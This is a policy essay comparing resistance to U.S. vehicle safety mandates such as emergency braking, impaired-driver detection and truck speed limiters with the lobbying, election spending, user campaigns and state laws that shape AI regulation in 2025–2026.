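An automatic emergency braking system uses sensors to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver, brakes if the driver does nothing, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. The 2021 infrastructure law required NHTSA to mandate such systems in all new passenger vehicles, and the agency issued its standard in 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. It would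 cost about $354 million a year, mostly for software, or less than $25 for each of the roughly 15 million new vehicles sold.

Most new cars can brake by themselves in some conditions. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to make a low-speed version standard equipment, and about 90 percent of new light vehicles had some form of automatic braking by 2022. But most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, which the promise did not cover. Under the 2024 standard, a car traveling at up to 62 mph must stop without touching the vehicle ahead. It must also avoid pedestrians in the dark, when 77 percent of pedestrian deaths occur.

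The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it said it supported automatic emergency braking, on which the industry had spent more than a billion dollars, but called the no-contact requirement "practically impossible with available technology." It preferred the European standard, which accepts a low-speed collision in some tests. Manufacturers also argued that a car that must always stop in time has to brake earlier, when the driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle.

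The association pointed out that only one car in NHTSA's tests had met the stopping requirements. NHTSA was encouraged that, five years before the deadline, apparently the same car had passed every test with a vehicle ahead except the hardest, which it passed in two of five attempts. The agency also argued that a standard may require more than any current car can do, citing *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, a 1972 ruling from the carmakers' first court fight over passive restraints.

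The other dispute was over whether drivers could turn the system off. Toyota, Volkswagen, Hyundai and others wanted an off switch, like the one for electronic stability control. They warned that customers would be annoyed, and the car dealers' association cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59 percent of respondents were satisfied with their emergency braking. NHTSA prohibited any control whose sole purpose is to disable the system, except in police cars. It dismissed "theoretical consumer dissatisfaction" because these systems had been on sale for years. But drivers of many of those cars could turn the system off, so their tolerance is weak evidence that drivers will accept one they cannot turn off.

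A court put the lawsuit on hold in February 2025 at the Transportation Department's request. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency said that 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in low light, and it asked for data on unexpected braking. Despite the headline, the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

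In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, called the delay unnecessary. She found it "particularly confounding" that the Transportation Department, which includes NHTSA, was hurrying to approve driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. By NHTSA's estimate, building cars to the old standard for two more years would lead to about 700 more deaths, minus those prevented by carmakers that comply early.

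### The "kill switch"

The 2021 law also told NHTSA to require technology that can passively detect an impaired driver, without a breath tube, and then prevent or limit the car's operation. The car might monitor the driver's eyes and steering or measure alcohol in the cabin air. The law cites an IIHS estimate that this could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year, about 26 times NHTSA's figure for emergency braking. Preventing that many deaths would require working technology in every car on the road, which would take decades.

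Congress wanted a final rule by November 2024. NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024 but had issued no regulations by late October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026). The agency has therefore not decided whether a driver could override the system.

Opponents call the device a "kill switch." Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky twice tried to stop NHTSA from spending money on the rule. The House rejected his first attempt 229 to 201 in November 2023 and his second 268 to 164 in January 2026, although Republicans held the majority both times. Representative Scott Perry of Pennsylvania is promoting a bill to repeal the requirement, citing privacy and cost (McGreevy 2026, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'*). The seat belt interlock never had a defender like Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which lobbied for this requirement.

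Social media posts in the summer of 2026 claimed that, from 2027, the government would be able to switch cars off remotely. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes's (2026) *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* both rejected this claim. The law requires cars to detect driver impairment but does not give officials remote control of them.

Mistakes are a more serious objection. NHTSA has warned that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy could still make millions of errors a year, Fix reports. Most drivers are sober, so even a low error rate would affect many of them. NHTSA's 2013–14 roadside survey found that 1.5 percent of drivers on weekend nights were over the legal limit. In a million such trips, a 99.9 percent accurate device would stop 14,985 drunk drivers and 985 sober ones, so about one stop in 16 would be a mistake. If only one driver in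 1,000 is drunk on a weekday morning, half of the stops would be mistakes. A sober driver who can't get to work has a stronger complaint than a driver in 1974 who only had to buckle up.

Opponents have lost both votes on funding, but no car has to have the device, mostly because the technology is difficult and NHTSA has been slow.

### Speed limiters for trucks

Engine computers in modern heavy trucks can cap speed, and many large fleets already use this feature. In 2006 the American Trucking Associations, which mainly represents trucking companies, joined the safety group Road Safe America and others in asking for a mandatory 68 mph limit, FleetOwner reports. In 2016, NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) proposed requiring a limiter, set at 60, 65 or 68 mph, that drivers could not override. They estimated that a 65 mph limit would save 63 to 214 lives a year.

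The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which says it represents 150,000 truckers, led the opposition. Its members lose income if they cover fewer miles. They also argued that trucks moving slower than the surrounding traffic cause crashes as cars try to pass. FMCSA revived the idea in 2022, but it and NHTSA withdrew the proposal in July 2025. Their withdrawal notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025), reports that more than 15,000 comments opposed the idea and about 300 supported it.

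The agencies gave two main reasons for dropping it. First, they had estimated how much less severe crashes would be at lower speeds, but not how many crashes limiters might prevent or cause. That omission mattered because studies of speed differences between cars and trucks disagree. Second, they expected emergency braking to prevent some of the same crashes. But fewer than half of the heaviest trucks sold in 2020 had emergency braking, and the federal requirement for it on heavy trucks had only been proposed, in 2023.

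The politics resembled Stigler's theory, at least at first. Large companies that already limited their trucks' speed wanted a rule that would bind their smaller rivals too. In *Truckers cheer DOT withdrawal of dangerous mandate*, OOIDA accused "big corporations" of using government to undercut small businesses. It also overstated the threat by saying the 2022 notice had considered a 60 mph cap, when that notice left the speed open.

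But the large companies lost the fight over speed limiters. The American Trucking Associations had accepted a 70 mph limit for trucks with certain safety features, Trucking Dive reports, yet it praised the "pro-trucker package" that ended the proposal. The package also funded truck parking and included other measures the companies liked. OOIDA had pushed for all nine of the package's measures, according to its magazine, Land Line, and speed limiters mattered far more to its members than to the big fleets. OOIDA now wants Congress to permanently bar FMCSA from requiring limiters, much as Congress did with the interlock.

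### Speed assistance in Europe

The European Union has required speed assistance in every new car since July 2024. The car detects the speed limit from road signs or a digital map. If the driver exceeds it, the car responds with a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or automatic slowing, depending on which the manufacturer chose. The driver can override any of these or switch the system off, but it turns on again the next time the car starts.

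The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigned for the rule, has said that such systems could eventually cut road deaths by 20 percent. That figure comes from research on devices that actively limit the car's speed, so it is too optimistic for a car that only beeps or one whose owner routinely turns the system off. Carmakers had lobbied for the gentler options. Great Britain has not adopted the requirement.

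American attempts have been more modest. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring new cars to sound a single alert when the driver went more than 10 mph over the limit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that vehicle standards were a federal matter. Virginia has allowed courts to order speed limiters for some dangerous drivers. Heavy Duty Trucking's *NYC Expands Speed, Pedestrian Safety Tech Across Fleet* (2026) reports that New York City is adding speed assistance to its own fleet as it buys and refits vehicles. The Virginia and New York City measures apply to offenders and employees, who have less political standing to object than ordinary car buyers.

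### Are driverless cars safer?

No one in the United States has to use a self-driving car, and federal policy so far has been to permit them. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the agency withdrew a planned oversight program the same month because companies had shown little interest in joining. In September the Transportation Department published a strategy that includes plans for rules on driverless trucks, according to Lockridge's *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026).

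An argument for requiring automated driving would have to rest on crash data, and the best data come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They built a benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage on similar roads in the same areas, and adjusted it for minor crashes that people never report. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark, 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. In the company's later tally, which covered 127 million miles to September 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was about 90 percent.

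The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would compare better. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo staff dealt with part of this problem by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent models. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Most of these miles were on city streets in places with little snow, and the results do not carry over to other companies' systems. Crash counts also leave out dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been passing stopped school buses.

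Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. If human drivers have r deaths per mile, a fleet with no deaths must drive m miles to show with 95 percent confidence that it does better, where

e^(−r × m) = 0.05, or m ≈ 3 / r.

About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower. If there were any deaths, the fleet would need to drive further. Kalra and Paddock made this argument for the research organization RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

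### Restricting human driving

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017) that society should eventually ban human driving. In their view, it is wrong to put automated cars on the road as long as the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars are safer, they wrote, a person who drives exposes others to an avoidable risk, as a drunk driver does now, so the law should prohibit human driving for the same reason it prohibits drunk driving.

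Their argument for a ban is clearly stronger than the case for helmet laws in one respect. Bad drivers kill pedestrians and other drivers, so an appeal to personal freedom does not settle the matter. The argument is weaker where it relies on a comparison with the average driver. Many drivers are much safer than average, and a state could act against the dangerous ones first, for instance by requiring alcohol interlocks or speed limiters in the cars of repeat offenders. Automated cars also do not yet serve most rural roads, and a ban would take away the only transport many people have.

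Alex Roy, a writer known for record-setting drives across the United States, founded the Human Driving Association in 2018, before anybody had proposed a ban on human driving. Its aim was to keep steering wheels in cars and defend a right to drive. The following year Roy went to work for Argo AI, a self-driving car company. The association seems to have had no effect on legislation, perhaps because, unlike ABATE, it had no existing law to campaign against.

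### Laws that require a human

Legislators have been much more willing to require human drivers than to restrict them. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill requiring a trained person aboard automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, and the state's labor federation backed it, and the Senate approved it 36 to 2. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, and a similar one in 2024, saying that state regulators already had the power they needed. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

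Kentucky compromised in 2024 with a law that legalized driverless vehicles but required a human in the heaviest automated trucks until July 2026. In New York, state law effectively keeps commercial robotaxis off the road. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing them outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. Defenders of human drivers have therefore had more success keeping existing restrictions than passing new ones.

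The unions argue that an 80,000-pound truck needs someone who can deal with a blown tire, ice or shifting cargo. The industry replies that software does not get tired, drunk or distracted, and that a person paid to watch a machine soon stops paying attention. There is little public evidence on driverless trucks, because they have driven far fewer miles than robotaxis. Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in May 2025 and within weeks put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although Aurora said its system did not need one.

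Both sides' safety arguments match their economic interests. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers, and the unions want to protect those jobs. Pay and benefits are roughly two fifths of the cost of running a truck, so a rule that keeps a person in the cab removes most of the reason to automate. Companies answer that long-haul jobs are hard to fill and that automation will create other work. That work may not go to the same people or the same towns.

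Lawyers have a stake too. In the opinion column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Trial lawyers have said they want injured people to keep the right to sue the companies, which is a reasonable demand even though they would earn fees from the lawsuits.

### Testing a prediction from the interlock

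The anger at the 1974 interlock suggests that drivers will put up with a device that rarely acts and that they can override, but resist one that blocks them. Five recent cases allow a rough test of this.

| Device | How often it affects a careful, sober driver | Can the driver override it? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | Rarely | Yes, most cars have an off switch | Required since the 2012 model year |
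| Emergency braking (US) | Rarely, apart from false alarms | No dedicated off switch | Required from 2029; NHTSA proposes 2031 |
| Impaired-driver detection (US) | Only by mistake | Undecided | Ordered in 2021, no rule yet |
| Truck speed limiter (US) | For hours on an open highway | No | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Speed assistance (EU) | Often | Yes | Required in all new cars since July 2024 |

The stability control and truck limiter cases fit the prediction well. Europe's speed assistance requirement is still in force even though the system constantly warns drivers, which suggests that being able to override a device matters more than how rarely it acts. But European drivers may be more used to such rules.

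Emergency braking fits the prediction less well. As predicted, drivers have not campaigned against it, but the standard is still in trouble because manufacturers object to what they would have to do to pass the tests. The interlock was maddening to use but cheap to build, so we can learn little from it about how an industry reacts to a demanding standard. California's governor vetoed the speed alert requirement, although it would have cost little and blocked nobody.

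People may resist a device before it exists, as they have with impaired-driver detection. Hardly any drivers have used it, so the opposition comes from what people imagine it will do. The opposition has been loud, but it lost support in the House between 2023 and 2026. If the interlock is a guide, the real test will come when sober drivers first find that their cars will not move.

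## Who is organized for and against AI rules

The AI industry organized at an earlier stage of regulation than motorcyclists or drivers did. AI investors and executives launched their first big election committee in August 2025, before Congress had passed any broad AI law. Motorcyclists formed ABATE four years after the federal helmet standard, and drivers wrote to Congress only after their cars would not start without a fastened seat belt.

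Other groups also have a stake in AI rules, and some want many more rules. The table shows where each group falls in Wilson's grid of costs and benefits.

| Group | What members could lose | Organization | Type of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and investors | Revenue, freedom to release models | Lobbyists, trade associations, election committees | Entrepreneurial when a rule restricts them; client when they seek to displace state laws |
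| Users attached to one chatbot | A companion or familiar tool | Online forums, petitions | Entrepreneurial, with users among the few who pay |
| Open-source developers | Freedom to publish models | Loose networks, often allied with investors | Entrepreneurial, as for companies |
| Actors, writers, musicians | Income, control of their work | Unions, trade associations | Interest-group |
| Residents near data centers | Cheap power, local amenity | Local campaigns | Interest-group |
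| Parents' and safety groups | Mostly a small share of a public risk | Nonprofits | They are the entrepreneurs |

AI companies appear in two of Wilson's categories because they resist rules that restrict them, but several also want preemption, a federal law that displaces state laws on the same matter. Preemption would help a few firms, while each person who lost a state protection would lose only a little.

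### Federal lobbying

A large AI company has enough at stake to pay for lobbying alone, so it easily meets Olson's condition. The chip designer Nvidia is an extreme example. Federal limits on selling its best chips to China cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to about $5 million in 2025, roughly a ten-thousandth of those lost sales. President Trump relaxed the limits in July 2025 and lifted them in December, but lobbying may not have been the reason, since Nvidia's chief executive also met him several times that year.

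Most of the figures below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), two analyses by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | April to June 2026 |
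|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |

Amazon, which neither analysis covers, spent $4.6 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

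Meta spent about 45 times as much on lobbying in 2025 as the two national riders' groups together spent in an average year of the decade to 2012. But Meta lobbies on much besides AI, including bills on children's online safety, and companies do not have to report how much they spend on each issue. Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals are a better guide to spending on AI itself. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that both companies spent more in the first quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Both spent even more in the second quarter.

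*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. POGO seems to count more kinds of spending than Issue One does. Its figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million. The growth is therefore more certain than the amounts. POGO also notes that some companies favor more oversight, so a company's side can't be inferred from its lobbying total.

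The number of companies, trade groups and nonprofits lobbying on AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles has also grown, from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, bases these figures on five years of federal disclosures. These organizations hired 3,570 lobbyists, about a quarter of all those working in Washington. Counting each lobbyist once for every client, corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the hiring, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the other 18 percent.

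Not all of the 82 percent oppose AI rules. The corporate clients include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, most of which buy AI rather than sell it. Some corporate lobbyists want restrictions. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. A songwriters' and publishers' society paid registered lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did.

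Bloomberg Government estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That figure includes some fees for other issues and leaves out companies' own staff. Firms also sell advice that they do not have to disclose. For example, Forbes Tate Partners, one of the top 20 firms by AI revenue, works on AI messaging for the defense company TurbineOne but is not registered to lobby for it. Federal filings also leave out lobbying in state capitols, where riders won their repeals and much of the fight over AI rules is happening.

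### Election money

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Most of the money came from two networks with opposing goals.

The political network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It launched with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Another network, Public First, wants stronger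 safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Meta concentrated on the states, with $65 million for state candidates. That money is not part of the $79 million, which covers only Congress.

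| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
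| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |

The New York primary was the biggest fight. Public First backed Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. It spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, but Bores lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result gave politicians little reason to avoid the subject.

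Leading the Future became more cautious after that. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

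Spending on safe seats inflates a committee's win rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI networks copied, advertised a 92 percent success rate. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spending on safe seats may still buy goodwill from the legislators who win them, which is closer to lobbying than to campaigning.

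Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, but their losses are hard to interpret because Democrats won control of Congress that night and many Republicans without AI money lost too. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine defeats for the side that crypto and AI committees backed in the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the money in those races came from crypto, including $64 million in Ohio. Nobody can tell from this count whether AI money won Graham a few votes or lost her some. A researcher would have to compare races that differed in little except the spending, and there were few such races.

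Not all donors are disclosed. In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put gifts from AI companies and their executives at over $180 million, counting groups that do not disclose their donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's findings, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

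### People who want to keep what they have

AI companies resemble the carmakers who fought airbags. The closest match to motorcyclists may be people attached to a particular AI model. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested on Reddit and X that they had lost a warmer personality, and some described losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

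In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Users campaigned under the slogan "keep4o." They posted testimonials, threatened to cancel subscriptions, and flooded the live chat of a show while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a guest. More than 20,000 people signed a petition. Some asked OpenAI to publish the model so that others could run it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule.

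ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.1 percent was at most about 800,000 people. If that many used GPT-4o and every signer was one of them, about one in 40 signed. Fewer than one in 100 licensed motorcyclists in Pennsylvania belonged to ABATE. But signing a petition takes a minute, while ABATE members paid dues and went to the capitol every year. The GPT-4o users had no meetings, no lobbyist and no legislator to sponsor a bill.

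The users also had no law to repeal. A company had taken the model away, and it could ignore them and lose some subscriptions, whereas a legislator who ignored the riders risked an organized campaign at the next election. The users' complaint would become political if a government restricted companion chatbots. Millions of people now use these products, and a rule that changed a chatbot's manner would annoy them in every conversation, much as the interlock annoyed drivers. The users would then probably have a wealthy ally in the companies that sell the products, which is help that riders never had from Harley-Davidson.

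Open-source developers did have such allies when they opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety testing for the largest AI models. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download and modify it. They feared that the bill would hold them responsible for what strangers did with a modified copy, and that nobody could shut down copies already on other people's computers. The bill's sponsor changed it to exempt copies outside the developer's control, but most opponents were not satisfied. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Meta, which published its own models, fought the bill alongside them, and the governor vetoed it.

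The open-source developers played a role similar to that of the small truckers who opposed speed limiters. Independent programmers and university researchers could object on principle, and legislators may have found them more sympathetic than a company with billions of dollars at stake. It is unclear how much they contributed, because the companies were lobbying for the same result.

### Groups that want restrictions

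Workers who compete with AI are organized in the most conventional way, through unions. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118, and both won contract terms limiting how studios could use AI. Strikes give unions leverage that riders never had. Unions also meet Olson's condition for organizing a large group, because members receive benefits, such as health coverage, that non-members do not. But their interest in AI rules is fairly narrow. An actor who wants control over a digital copy of their face may not care whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities.

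Musicians, artists and publishers have gone to court as well as to Congress. AI companies had faced at least 41 lawsuits over copyrighted training material by early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. This fits what Wilson calls interest-group politics, because both sides can afford lawyers.

Parents' groups began with a few families. In September 2025, parents whose teenage children had died after long conversations with chatbots testified before a Senate subcommittee. One couple had sued OpenAI over their son's use of GPT-4o, the model that other users were campaigning to keep. Like Caroline Found's friends in Iowa, who campaigned for a helmet law after her death, these parents have strong personal reasons to act but need an organization that will lobby every year. National children's groups already lobby about social media and can take up the parents' cause, which gives them a better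 chance than Found's friends had.

Residents who oppose data centers have won the most votes. On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reports. A data center makes noise, takes up land and sometimes raises electricity bills in one community, while its customers may be anywhere, so neighbors have a direct reason to organize. Companies have responded by hiring more lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 68 lobbyists who named data centers in their filings in 2022 and more than 400 in 2025. In November 2025, technology and energy companies announced a new trade group to lobby on the issue, chaired by a former senator and a former representative.

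These votes were held only where somebody had objected strongly enough to force a ballot, so they overstate opposition elsewhere. They also limit buildings, not AI systems, and someone who votes against a data center because of its power use may have no view on model testing.

AI safety organizations most closely resemble Wilson's policy entrepreneurs. They warn of harms that could affect everyone, including catastrophes, but few of the people they hope to protect are members. They rely on donors, researchers and press attention, as Ralph Nader did in 1966.

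On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organizers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

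The statement exposed a division among people who favor stronger rules. Anthropic has paid for much of the campaign for safeguards. Trumbull's theory implies that this makes Anthropic a valuable ally, while Stigler's theory gives a reason to suspect its motives. Safety groups have to decide whether a company they distrust is still a worthwhile ally. Riders' groups also quarreled, but they all wanted the same bill.

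### How many people vote on it

Polls show broad support for AI rules. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Issue One's figure of roughly 80 percent appears to come from this survey.

That question was easy to answer because most respondents would not notice if AI developed more slowly. It also combined safety with data security, so some of the 80 percent may have been thinking mainly about privacy. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults, half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026, about a third of respondents told Pew that data centers are mostly bad for energy costs, the environment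 and life in the surrounding area.

None of these questions measures how many people would change their vote over AI, and the intensity inequality, O × p > S × q, depends on that number. If a district's 100,000 voters divided as Gallup's respondents did, 80,000 would favor rules and 9,000 would want fewer. The 9,000 would outweigh the 80,000 only if they were about nine times as likely to change their vote over AI.

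Riders could plausibly meet that condition because a helmet bothered them on every trip. A rule on AI developers would not affect most of the 9,000 so personally. GPT-4o's users felt a personal loss, but 0.1 percent of the district is only 100 people. If half of them voted solely on chatbot rules, one in 1,600 supporters of the rules could cancel them out by doing the same.

A legislator who supports AI rules therefore has little to fear from votes alone. The industry's influence probably depends more on money, access, and the argument that rules would put the United States behind its rivals. A super PAC can also attack a candidate on another subject, so the voters it persuades need not care about AI. The inequality counts only people who vote on the issue itself, so it understates what $8.1 million can do in a primary.

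It is less clear whether supporters of rules choose candidates based on the issue. The ballot measures cannot settle this, because every voter is asked the question directly. The 40 rejections show which side had more voters in those places, not how many of them would have chosen a senator based on a data center.

AI appears to be starting to matter in ordinary elections. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped shape key races. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. Bores said that the money spent on the New York primary "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

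If Bores is right, the industry's spending may have raised q, the share of supporters who vote on the issue. The riders' lobbying rarely had that effect, because car drivers hardly noticed it. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But much of the anger was about data centers, and a legislator could satisfy those voters by blocking one without voting for any rule on what AI systems may do.

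## Which AI rules have passed, been weakened or been blocked

Several of the strongest AI restrictions passed since 2024 lost much of their force before companies had to comply. As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law on the safety of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Three states had modest laws, and the European Union had postponed the most demanding part of its AI Act. Legislators acted faster against fake sexual images of real people.

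### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose violation led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for changes and then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and could miss smaller, dangerous ones.

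Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The full duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of that revenue. The law has no audit or shutdown requirements and no liability for disasters.

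New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened before becoming law. The version passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. The law takes effect in January 2027.

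Illinois has since become the third state with a law of this type. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on that approach. The largest developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them to, so the consensus covers the duties that require the least change from them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making the state laws the model for a federal one, which it called "reverse federalism," according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Stigler would have expected a large company to support a standard it already meets.

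### Colorado

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and it required the businesses to assess the systems' effects every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but asked for revisions before it took effect, as National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026) recounts.

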